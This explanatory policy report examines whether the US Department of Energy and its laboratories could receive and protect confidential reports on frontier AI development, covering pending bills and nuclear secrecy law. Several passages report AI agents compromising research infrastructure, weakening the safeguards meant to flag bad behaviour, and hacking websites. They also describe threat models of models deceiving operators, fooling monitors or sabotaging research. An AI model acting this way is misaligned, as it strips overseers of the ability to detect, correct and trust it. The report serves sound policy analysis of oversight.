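# The Department of Energy and its national laboratories as holders of information on frontier AI development

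## What are the Department of Energy and its laboratories, and what AI information would they hold?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is the cabinet department responsible for energy, nuclear weapons and much of the federal government's research in the physical sciences. Congress created it in 1977, but the government set up its laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge during the Second World War to help build the atomic bomb. Most of DOE's 17 national laboratories do largely open research on subjects such as particle physics, materials and batteries, while three exist mainly to design and maintain nuclear weapons.

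AI companies increasingly use AI to do the research that produces their next models. If the US government wanted to follow that work, companies would have to file AI development reports, which are confidential accounts of their unreleased models and of how they use AI in their own research. An agency would have to safeguard those reports, and the Department of Energy (DOE) is a candidate because it has long experience with secret technical information. Whether DOE suits the job depends partly on its structure, which is unusual among federal departments.

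### The structure of the department

Federal employees staff the headquarters in Washington, where program offices decide which research to fund. *DOE Activities and Costs to Oversee Investments* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined three of these offices and found that they drew on several sources of advice to choose research areas for the laboratories, universities and industry. One of the three, the Office of Science, oversees ten laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest. Other offices oversee four more laboratories, which work on energy technology or on cleaning up old weapons sites.

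The remaining three, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the weapon's other parts. Congress made the NNSA semi-autonomous. Its administrator answers to the Secretary of Energy, but officials elsewhere in the department cannot give orders to its staff. An instruction to both Oak Ridge and Livermore about AI reports would therefore have to come from the top of the department.

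The weapons laboratories are also the largest. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), an analysis for Congress, lists what 16 of the laboratories spent on federally funded research in fiscal year 2024. The total is about $21.3 billion, half of it spent by the three weapons laboratories.

DOE is also part of the US intelligence community through its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. This headquarters office relies on laboratory scientists to assess foreign nuclear and technical programmes and works to protect the laboratories from spies. According to DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the department is developing language-model tools for its intelligence analysts.

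Most people who work at the laboratories are not federal employees, because contractors run 16 of the 17. DOE staffs the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. A physicist at Livermore works for Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, and one at Lawrence Berkeley works for the University of California. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. According to the DOE Lab Commission (2015), a panel that reviewed the laboratories, the government sets strategy and programmes and the contractor decides how to carry them out.

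The government chose this arrangement to recruit and keep scientists. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, as Gallo explains, and long contracts give staff some stability. Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. But in 2018 DOE replaced the operator of Los Alamos with a new partnership, Triad National Security, because of concerns about the previous operator's performance, including on health and safety. The University of California was part of both the old and new management.

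Federal procurement rules allow these contractor-run laboratories more access to sensitive and proprietary data than an ordinary contractor would get. In return, a laboratory must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to the sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, but Gallo notes that this ban does not extend to its parent organisation. An AI company that might have to hand over research secrets would therefore want to know how the people who read its report are kept separate from the rest of the university or corporation that employs them.

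### Why a government might want reports

Governments can examine an AI model once a company releases it, but the company may use it in its own research for months before then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong during that time. A model that pursued goals its developer did not intend, or that an intruder had tampered with, could distort safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or poison the next model's training data, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would also appear during internal use.

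The companies' own figures suggest that this process has at least begun. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) put the work of AI agents in its research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In May, the agents' total was still below the human total. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured results instead. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to prove this.

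Some of the pressure for disclosure comes from inside the industry. OpenAI argued in the same post that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and conceded that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already discovered in July 2026 that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and had stopped some training for two weeks. A government that relies on published accounts learns of such events when the company chooses to describe them.

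Charnock and colleagues cite two existing reporting duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement for confidential reporting. SB 53 does not specify which facts about internal models a company should disclose, and Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap.

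### What a report would contain

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or the upkeep of core systems, whether or not the public can use it. This makes sense for a government reader, because a released model can do as much damage inside a training system as an unreleased one.

| Category | Sample disclosures |
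|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing for running models that goes to these models; any large lead over released models, for example in hacking |
| Usage | The tasks the models do; whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews |
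| Safety mitigations | The monitoring and logging in place; whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, such as a model altering its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model); who may use the models; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Companies have begun to publish entries of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, includes figures that would belong under usage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success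 also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

OpenAI's numbers are hard to interpret without the accompanying notes. The company warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so part of the rise could reflect better delegation rather than better models. The numbers are also hard to compare with another company's. Anthropic calculated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, that the index weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. An official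 therefore could not conclude from OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent that OpenAI was further along.

An entry under capabilities might give a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI laboratories rarely share such data. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anyone checking compliance would also need the figures for unreleased models.

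Computing power is another capabilities entry, and it is more useful when broken down by model. In August, after early signs that Astra, its strongest model, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI found that computing used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85 percent of the drop. A report that gave only the total would have shown almost no change that week.

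Examples for safety mitigations and governance tend to be descriptions rather than numbers. A safety entry should record events like the one OpenAI disclosed in October, when it said two internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad AI behaviour. For governance, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's rule that its Mythos Preview model undergo a 24-hour period of alignment stress tests before staff got wide access.

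Disclosing information in each category carries risks for the company. News of a shift of computing toward internal research can alert competitors and may push them to speed up their own. A precise account of a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving the public high-level summaries, and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the detail through secure channels. They mention METR, California's emergency services office and the EU's AI Office as possible recipients. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They single out four disclosures as the most useful for the least burden: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the gap between internal and released models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-system changes that a human expert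 reviews.

That answer works only if the secure channel is good enough for companies to share the important material through it. METR's experience gives some idea of how much they hold back from the public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from the published version most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A government holder would be asking companies for this kind of unpublished evidence.

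### An invented example

The following report is invented, as are its figures. Suppose a frontier AI company sends the government a quarterly report with three items:

- **(a)** AI agents carried out 60 percent of the company's research tasks last quarter without a human reviewing the result.
- **(b)** The company's newest model owes much of its improvement to an unpublished training method, which the report describes in enough detail for a specialist to repeat it.
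- **(c)** In a test before internal deployment, the model gave the testers help relevant to nuclear weapons. The report includes the questions and the answers.

Item (a) is a usage figure that would interest investors and competitors but wouldn't help a thief build anything. Item (b) goes beyond the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose, but a company would struggle to explain a sudden jump in capability without touching on it. A rival or foreign government that obtained it could save months of work. Item (c) might be dangerous for anyone to read. The company's staff may be unable to tell whether it is, because judging whether an answer about weapon design is correct takes knowledge that the government keeps secret.

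Four terms describe how the government would guard such material. Classification is an official decision that releasing certain information would harm national security, so only approved people may see it. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Need-to-know is the rule that even a cleared person may see a secret only if their work requires it. Confidential business information is commercial material that a company gives the government and that the law protects from release even though it is not classified. Information on nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which could matter for item (c).

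### The five tasks of a holder

Holding the reports involves five jobs: receiving them, storing them, understanding them, testing them, and passing them on or acting on them. An agency can be good at some of these jobs but not others.

Receiving reports requires a channel through which companies can file them, and either the legal power to require them or an agreement under which companies send them. Someone would also have to check for missing information and, for example, send back item (a) if it didn't explain what the company counts as a task or as a review. With several companies filing every 90 days, the work would be steady and would need permanent staff.

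Storing this information means keeping it from unauthorized people for years, through changes of contractor and administration. Item (b) is the hardest to protect, because a single copy in the wrong hands destroys its value to the company. Secure computers help, as do short access lists and records of who opened which file.

Understanding this information requires people who know how AI companies work. A reader of item (a) would have to ask whether the 60 percent consisted of trivial checks or changes to the next model's training, and whether the company had counted the same way last quarter. Most people with technical training at DOE work for contractors in the laboratories, while the officials who would need their advice work at headquarters.

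Testing means checking what a company wrote against the model itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a report alone is hard to verify, because a developer could understate a risk if nobody outside had access to its models and internal systems. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because false written claims could later embarrass a company, but that protects only against lies that somebody uncovers. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an outside tester, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. For item (c), testers would also need clearances and a working knowledge of nuclear weapons, which METR's staff would not ordinarily have.

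The government passes on or acts on what it has learned when, for example, it warns another agency, briefs the White House, publishes a summary, or, if the law allows it, orders a company to stop. Laboratory staff can advise on these decisions but cannot make them, because federal procurement rules reserve the exercise of government authority for federal officials.

The tasks also conflict. Storage is safest when few people have access, but understanding and testing improve as more specialists join, and each warning to another agency creates another copy to protect. The government could give all five tasks to one agency or divide them, for instance by having one agency receive the reports and another test the models. In a divided system, the agency that receives the reports might never need to share item (b), but it would have to send item (c) to whoever could judge it.

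## Who has proposed giving the Department this role?

Members of Congress have made the main proposals, none of which has become law. The most far-reaching is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let the Secretary of Energy demand almost anything about an advanced AI model, including the model itself, but would not require companies to file regular reports on AI development.

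### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company could build a smaller model that was very good at AI research without reaching the threshold.

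Every developer of a system above the threshold would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at DOE and provide any information the program requested. DOE could request the system's code, training data and model weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its training and architecture. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, ask companies for facts about a model, not a copy of it. With the weights and code, officials could run the model to check a company's claims, but anyone who stole them from DOE could also run it.

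The hypothetical report in the previous section included an unpublished training method, which the Secretary clearly could demand under this clause. It is less clear that the Secretary could demand the share of research tasks that AI agents carry out without review, because that figure describes how the company works rather than how the model is built. DOE would have to argue that it needed the figure, and could point out that the bill requires it to analyse "automated AI development capabilities" for Congress.

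The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without meeting these duties. It defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, including through an open-source release. Anyone who broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum and does not specify which official would impose the fine.

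The senators' bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step. DOE would give the company a formal report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model even if the results were alarming. Press accounts described a stronger bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the ban would last until a model met required safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval" before deployment.

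Reason also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." That overstates the text, but the bill never defines participation, so a Secretary who wanted to delay a release could insist that participation includes finishing every test, or could keep requesting information. The company would risk the fine if it released the model in the meantime.

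The programme would offer "standardized and classified" testing, using red teams, groups that attack a model to find its flaws, and, where feasible, classified assessments by outsiders. It would aim to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include weaponization by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of a model's operators, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. DOE's laboratories know a great deal about weapons and power grids, but they have no special ability to predict how AI will affect wages. The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots do every day. It mentions neither the national laboratories nor the NNSA, so the Secretary would decide who did the testing.

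DOE would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme and 360 days to recommend to Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, covering licensing, certification and the continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If it used all of the first 90 days, it would have about nine months to test models and write the plan. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The plan could recommend handing oversight to a new agency, so the senators left open whether DOE would keep the role.

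The clause that attracted the most attention tells DOE to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. DOE would only draft options and would gain no power to take over a company. Still, companies might answer DOE's questions less openly if the office collecting their secrets was also studying whether the government should own them.

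### Whether the bill reaches unreleased models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, was largely favourable to the bill in its analysis *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But MIRI identified a gap in the bill, which does not require companies to disclose anything before they begin training a model or using it internally.

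MIRI's analysis is correct about automatic disclosure, but it understates the power the Secretary would have over unreleased models. The ban on deployment would not apply to a model that stays inside the company. However, the separate duties to participate and to answer requests cover anyone who designs, produces or owns an advanced system for use in commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". The fine also applies to those duties. The Secretary could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model and fine the company for each day it refused.

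This power would be difficult to use. The Secretary would have to know what to ask for, and no clause requires a company to announce that it has a new model. DOE could try making a standing request for an update every 90 days, in effect a regular report, but a company might dispute that the programme needed it. Companies could also contest the definitions. An advanced system is one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of computing, so a model still in training may not count yet, despite the reference to training runs. A company could also argue that a model it built only for its own research was not for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

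Companies send quarterly summaries under California's SB 53 without being asked, but they largely decide what goes into them. DOE could demand far more detail under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but its staff would first have to think of asking for it.

### Secrecy and money

The senators' bill has no confidentiality clause. The testing would be classified, but the bill does not say how DOE should treat the code, data and training methods that companies hand over. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, objected that nothing in the bill would limit DOE's sharing of this information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Other laws already protect commercial secrets from release, so a public request would not automatically expose a training method. But the bill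 does not restrict which other agencies could receive the information.

The senators also did not include any funding. DOE would have to hire testers, build secure systems and start work within 90 days using money Congress had given it for other purposes.

It could not easily take that money from the weapons laboratories. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an enacted provision reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, limits the NNSA's AI research funds to the agency's nuclear security missions. The weapons laboratories may still support a national security AI programme for a customer outside DOE if the customer pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with their nuclear mission. On its face, the law would make it easier for the Commerce Department to pay Livermore to test whether a model deceives its operators than for another DOE office to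 do so. Congress could change this in a later act, but S. 2938 does not address it.

### What happened to the bill, and its successors

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the senators introduced it. In June 2026, *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, still listed that referral as the latest action, and LegiPlex, another tracker, had found no companion bill. The committee oversees CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

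Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor of the bill in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, because she chairs a subcommittee, there might now be enough influence to get the committee to consider the bill, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

That month Blackburn also released a discussion draft of a much larger package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. One part would create the same evaluation programme at DOE, with the same duty to provide information and the same ban on deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Another part would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, which would leave the government with two AI evaluation bodies in different departments. In June, *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported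 that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, intended to take up AI legislation in July but had not said which proposals. The newsletter said passage was likely to be difficult.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

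Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. In October, the senior Democrat on the Commerce committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If both chambers don't pass S. 2938 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

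In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. It would direct the NNSA to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. It would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Those developers would provide "secure access and technical information", and the bill includes protections for their trade secrets. Secure access might let DOE test a model without keeping a copy of the weights. Like the Senate programme, the House programme would report to Congress every year and last seven years.

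The ATOMIC Act would cover much less of what an AI development report contains. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) listed the incidents the bill addresses, which include a model producing Restricted Data, helping someone build or acquire a nuclear weapon, and scheming in ways that involve nuclear facilities. DOE could use the bill to examine the test in the invented report where a model gave help relevant to nuclear weapons, but it would have little reason to ask what share of a company's research AI agents now do. The narrower scope avoids the funding restriction in the 2026 defence act, since nuclear risk is clearly part of the NNSA's mission. As of late July the bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

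### Earlier AI assignments at DOE

Before any of these bills existed, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Energy to lead the development of testbeds, national security protections and assessments of AI applications. But the order required companies to report on their largest training runs to the Commerce Department rather than DOE. It set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Hawley and Blumenthal later chose. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

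In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden gave DOE the more specific job of developing the ability, mainly through the NNSA, to run classified and unclassified tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA was already testing Anthropic's model Claude for such risks. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the government's main contact for AI companies, so DOE's role was again to run specialist tests rather than to receive general reports. Trump signed a new national security memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026, and the 2024 instructions may no longer bind the department.

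Congress considered a third approach in the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia sponsored the bill with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, and most of its provisions concerned DOE's own research. The department would have set up at least eight AI research centres at the laboratories, hired at least 500 researchers and built new models and computers.

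The bill also included a programme to evaluate AI risks, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. DOE would have listed the risks relevant to its missions, such as AI's ability to generate classified information, help with nuclear weapons or malware, deceive its operators, or act on its own against human intentions. The programme would have studied many of the same dangers as Hawley and Blumenthal's later proposal, with far more money, but companies would not have had to supply anything. They could have partnered with DOE, which would have had to protect the information they shared. The bill never passed, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists it as defunct.

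### The case for choosing DOE

Supporters of these bills have mostly argued for federal testing in general and said much less about why DOE should do it. When Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, he said it would ensure that "a federal entity is on the lookout", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. Neither argument depends on which department runs the programme. In its analysis, MIRI also praised the bill for giving the government advance knowledge of powerful models and setting a precedent for mandatory evaluation, but did not compare DOE with other agencies.

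The 2024 Manchin bill came closer to making a case for the department itself. Its findings cited the more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the laboratories, their experience with large computers, and the NNSA's classified computing. A DOE office that received AI development reports could have those staff interpret them, and could store or test sensitive material on those systems. However, the bill cited these strengths to justify spending on DOE's own AI research, and people who are good at building scientific models may not know how a commercial AI company works.

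Maloy gave the clearest reason for choosing DOE, but only for nuclear risks. In the announcement of the ATOMIC Act, Maloy said the country already has "the world's leading nuclear security experts in our National Laboratories". A civilian agency would struggle to copy that expertise because so much of it is secret. The argument is much weaker for a report on how quickly AI agents are improving a company's training methods, because nuclear expertise is little help in understanding that.

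### The case against

The most detailed objection came in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Dean Ball works. It criticised Blackburn's draft, but its points about model evaluation apply equally to S. 2938. It agreed that the government needs the capacity to evaluate frontier AI, but argued that there was no reason to build that capacity at DOE when CAISI already works with both the developers and the national laboratories. It also called the DOE programme an unfunded mandate.

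The Foundation also argued that collecting model weights would create a new target for foreign spies. The weights represent billions of dollars of investment and can fit on a thumb drive, and intruders have repeatedly broken into DOE's systems. Its examples included 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014 and a July 2025 breach at the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

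DOE could reduce the risk of model weights being stolen by testing models on the company's premises or asking only for written reports, although a report that described a new training method would still be worth stealing. The objection about duplication is harder to address, because a second office at DOE would need to offer something that CAISI could not get by asking the laboratories for help, and none of the bills specifies what that would be.

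The Foundation also preferred voluntary testing to legal compulsion, and the Trump administration has since taken that approach. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which calls on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. S. 2938 gives DOE no explicit authority to regulate AI, but Coyle argued that the bill's compulsory disclosure, backed by heavy fines, would be regulation in practice and was certain to grow into active regulation. Reason argued that developers would spend time and money on compliance that could otherwise help keep the United States ahead in AI.

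Doubts about the role have also come from inside DOE's laboratories. In 2023 Rick Stevens, who led the computing, environment and life sciences directorate at Argonne National Laboratory, was helping to promote a multibillion-dollar AI research programme to Congress. He told a DOE advisory committee that only DOE and the NNSA could do this kind of research, but that DOE was "probably not the right organization" to take charge of monitoring and regulating AI (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*).

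Stevens was speaking as a laboratory executive, not announcing DOE policy. The comment also predates every bill discussed here, and the laboratories had an interest in presenting themselves to Congress as research partners rather than regulators. Even so, Stevens chose to leave this part out while asking for a much larger AI role for DOE. Stevens objected only to DOE taking the lead, which would still allow it to test models or store sensitive files for another agency.

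### Proposals from outside Congress

Think tanks and academics have written about what companies should report but have shown little interest in sending the reports to DOE. In April 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to the reports that companies must write about the risks of internal deployment. It is based on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, none of which gives DOE a role. Charnock and colleagues wrote for the same three sets of rules and do not include DOE among the recipients they mention.

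MIRI has come closest to proposing DOE as a recipient of AI development reports. In its analysis, MIRI recommended giving the DOE programme in S. 2938 access to information about systems still in training or in internal use, but did not say how often companies should report or how DOE should protect what they sent.

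## Would the Department's secrecy laws cover AI development reports?

The Department's secrecy laws mostly would not cover AI development reports. DOE administers one of the strictest secrecy laws in the United States, but that law covers only nuclear information. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no confidentiality clause, so a company's account of its training methods would have roughly the same legal protection at DOE as at any other department. The exception is the results of nuclear-related tests in a report, over which DOE has special powers that extend to the copies in the company's own files.

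### How nuclear information becomes secret

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Quist explains why the category is so broad in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules. The first draft of the 1946 law would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. The final law restricted almost everything, because legislators found it hard to separate the two and because news of Soviet spying on nuclear work in the United States and Canada made them more cautious.

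Information on these subjects is secret from the moment somebody produces it, a principle known as "born secret" or "born classified". No official has to mark it as classified, and the government does not have to own it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any secret documents, would hold Restricted Data. According to Quist, the principle is based on the assumption that a new discovery might be important enough to national security to need immediate control.

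*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), DOE's current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, softens this in practice. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until DOE's Director of Classification examines it. The director considers, among other things, whether the information would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, whether experts already know it, and whether the public would benefit from its publication. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. The rule also forbids officials to use classification to restrain competition and presumes that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, is unclassified.

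As an extra safeguard, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare private information Restricted Data if it was generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and DOE must publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. A company could therefore hold material that the law presumes to be secret before any official has looked at it.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. Under the U.S. Code, DOE declassifies it by finding that publication would not pose an undue risk to the common defence and security. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the declassification, and the President settles any dispute. A leak does not end the secrecy either. DOE's rule forbids people with access to such data from confirming or commenting on suspected Restricted Data that appears in public.

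The penalties for disclosing the data depend on the person's state of mind. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* provides for up to life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the person only had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

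Most other US secrets are national security information, which is classified under a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). The order allows an authorized official to classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall under one of eight headings, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. One heading is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so some AI information could qualify. The official must also set an end date, in most cases no more than 25 years away. A training method that exists only inside a company does not become secret under this order, even if it would be very useful to a foreign government.

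### KMS Fusion

Private companies have run into the nuclear secrecy law before. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, asked Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had once worked at Los Alamos, to attend a fusion conference organized by the Soviet Union. He came back excited about using lasers to produce fusion energy. According to Scienceline, the commission was not interested, so Brueckner got money for theoretical studies from the Defense Department. When computer simulations looked promising, he took the idea to Kip Siegel, a physicist who ran a company called KMS Industries.

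Laser fusion compresses a tiny fuel pellet until its atoms fuse, and some of the physics is relevant to hydrogen bombs. In an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to the commission's headquarters to tell its Director of Classification about the work. KMS tried to patent its ideas and obtained the commission's approval to continue. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a post on a personal blog, reports that the government justified treating the work as secret by citing Brueckner's time at Los Alamos. It adds that Brueckner could publish details only after John Nuckolls, a scientist at Livermore, had published research on a related approach.

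Despite the secrecy, KMS Fusion, formed in 1971, produced the country's first thermonuclear neutrons from laser fusion on 1 May 1974, according to GAO. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that Brueckner's patent applications led the government to declassify Nuckolls' earliest work. But Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that significant parts of Livermore's research stayed classified until a DOE decision in December 1993. Private firms now work on laser fusion much more openly. One of them, Focused Energy, says it is building on Livermore's results and has raised more than $200 million.

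KMS needed permission from the commission, whose own laboratory was working on the same problem. The commission may have had good security reasons for each decision, but a company can't easily tell whether officials are protecting the country or their own programme. An AI company would face the same difficulty if DOE could declare the company's training methods secret, because DOE's laboratories also build AI models. The present ban on classifying information to restrain competition would help only if the company could find out why officials had classified its methods.

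### United States v. The Progressive

The best-known test of the born-secret principle was the government's lawsuit against the magazine *The Progressive*. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, recount that the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and DOE employees and put together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent Morland's article to DOE to check its technical accuracy. DOE replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

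Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’*, a newspaper column written while the case was pending, that under its theory the government had to prove only that the article met the definition in the Act and that the publisher had the required knowledge. It did not need to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

The magazine argued that the material was already public. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that some of it was, but found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not available elsewhere. He thought a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner, although it was not a set of instructions: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He decided that nuclear war would be a worse result of a mistaken ruling than a serious restriction on the press,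 and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He noted that, to the court's knowledge, no US court had restrained a publication in this way before.

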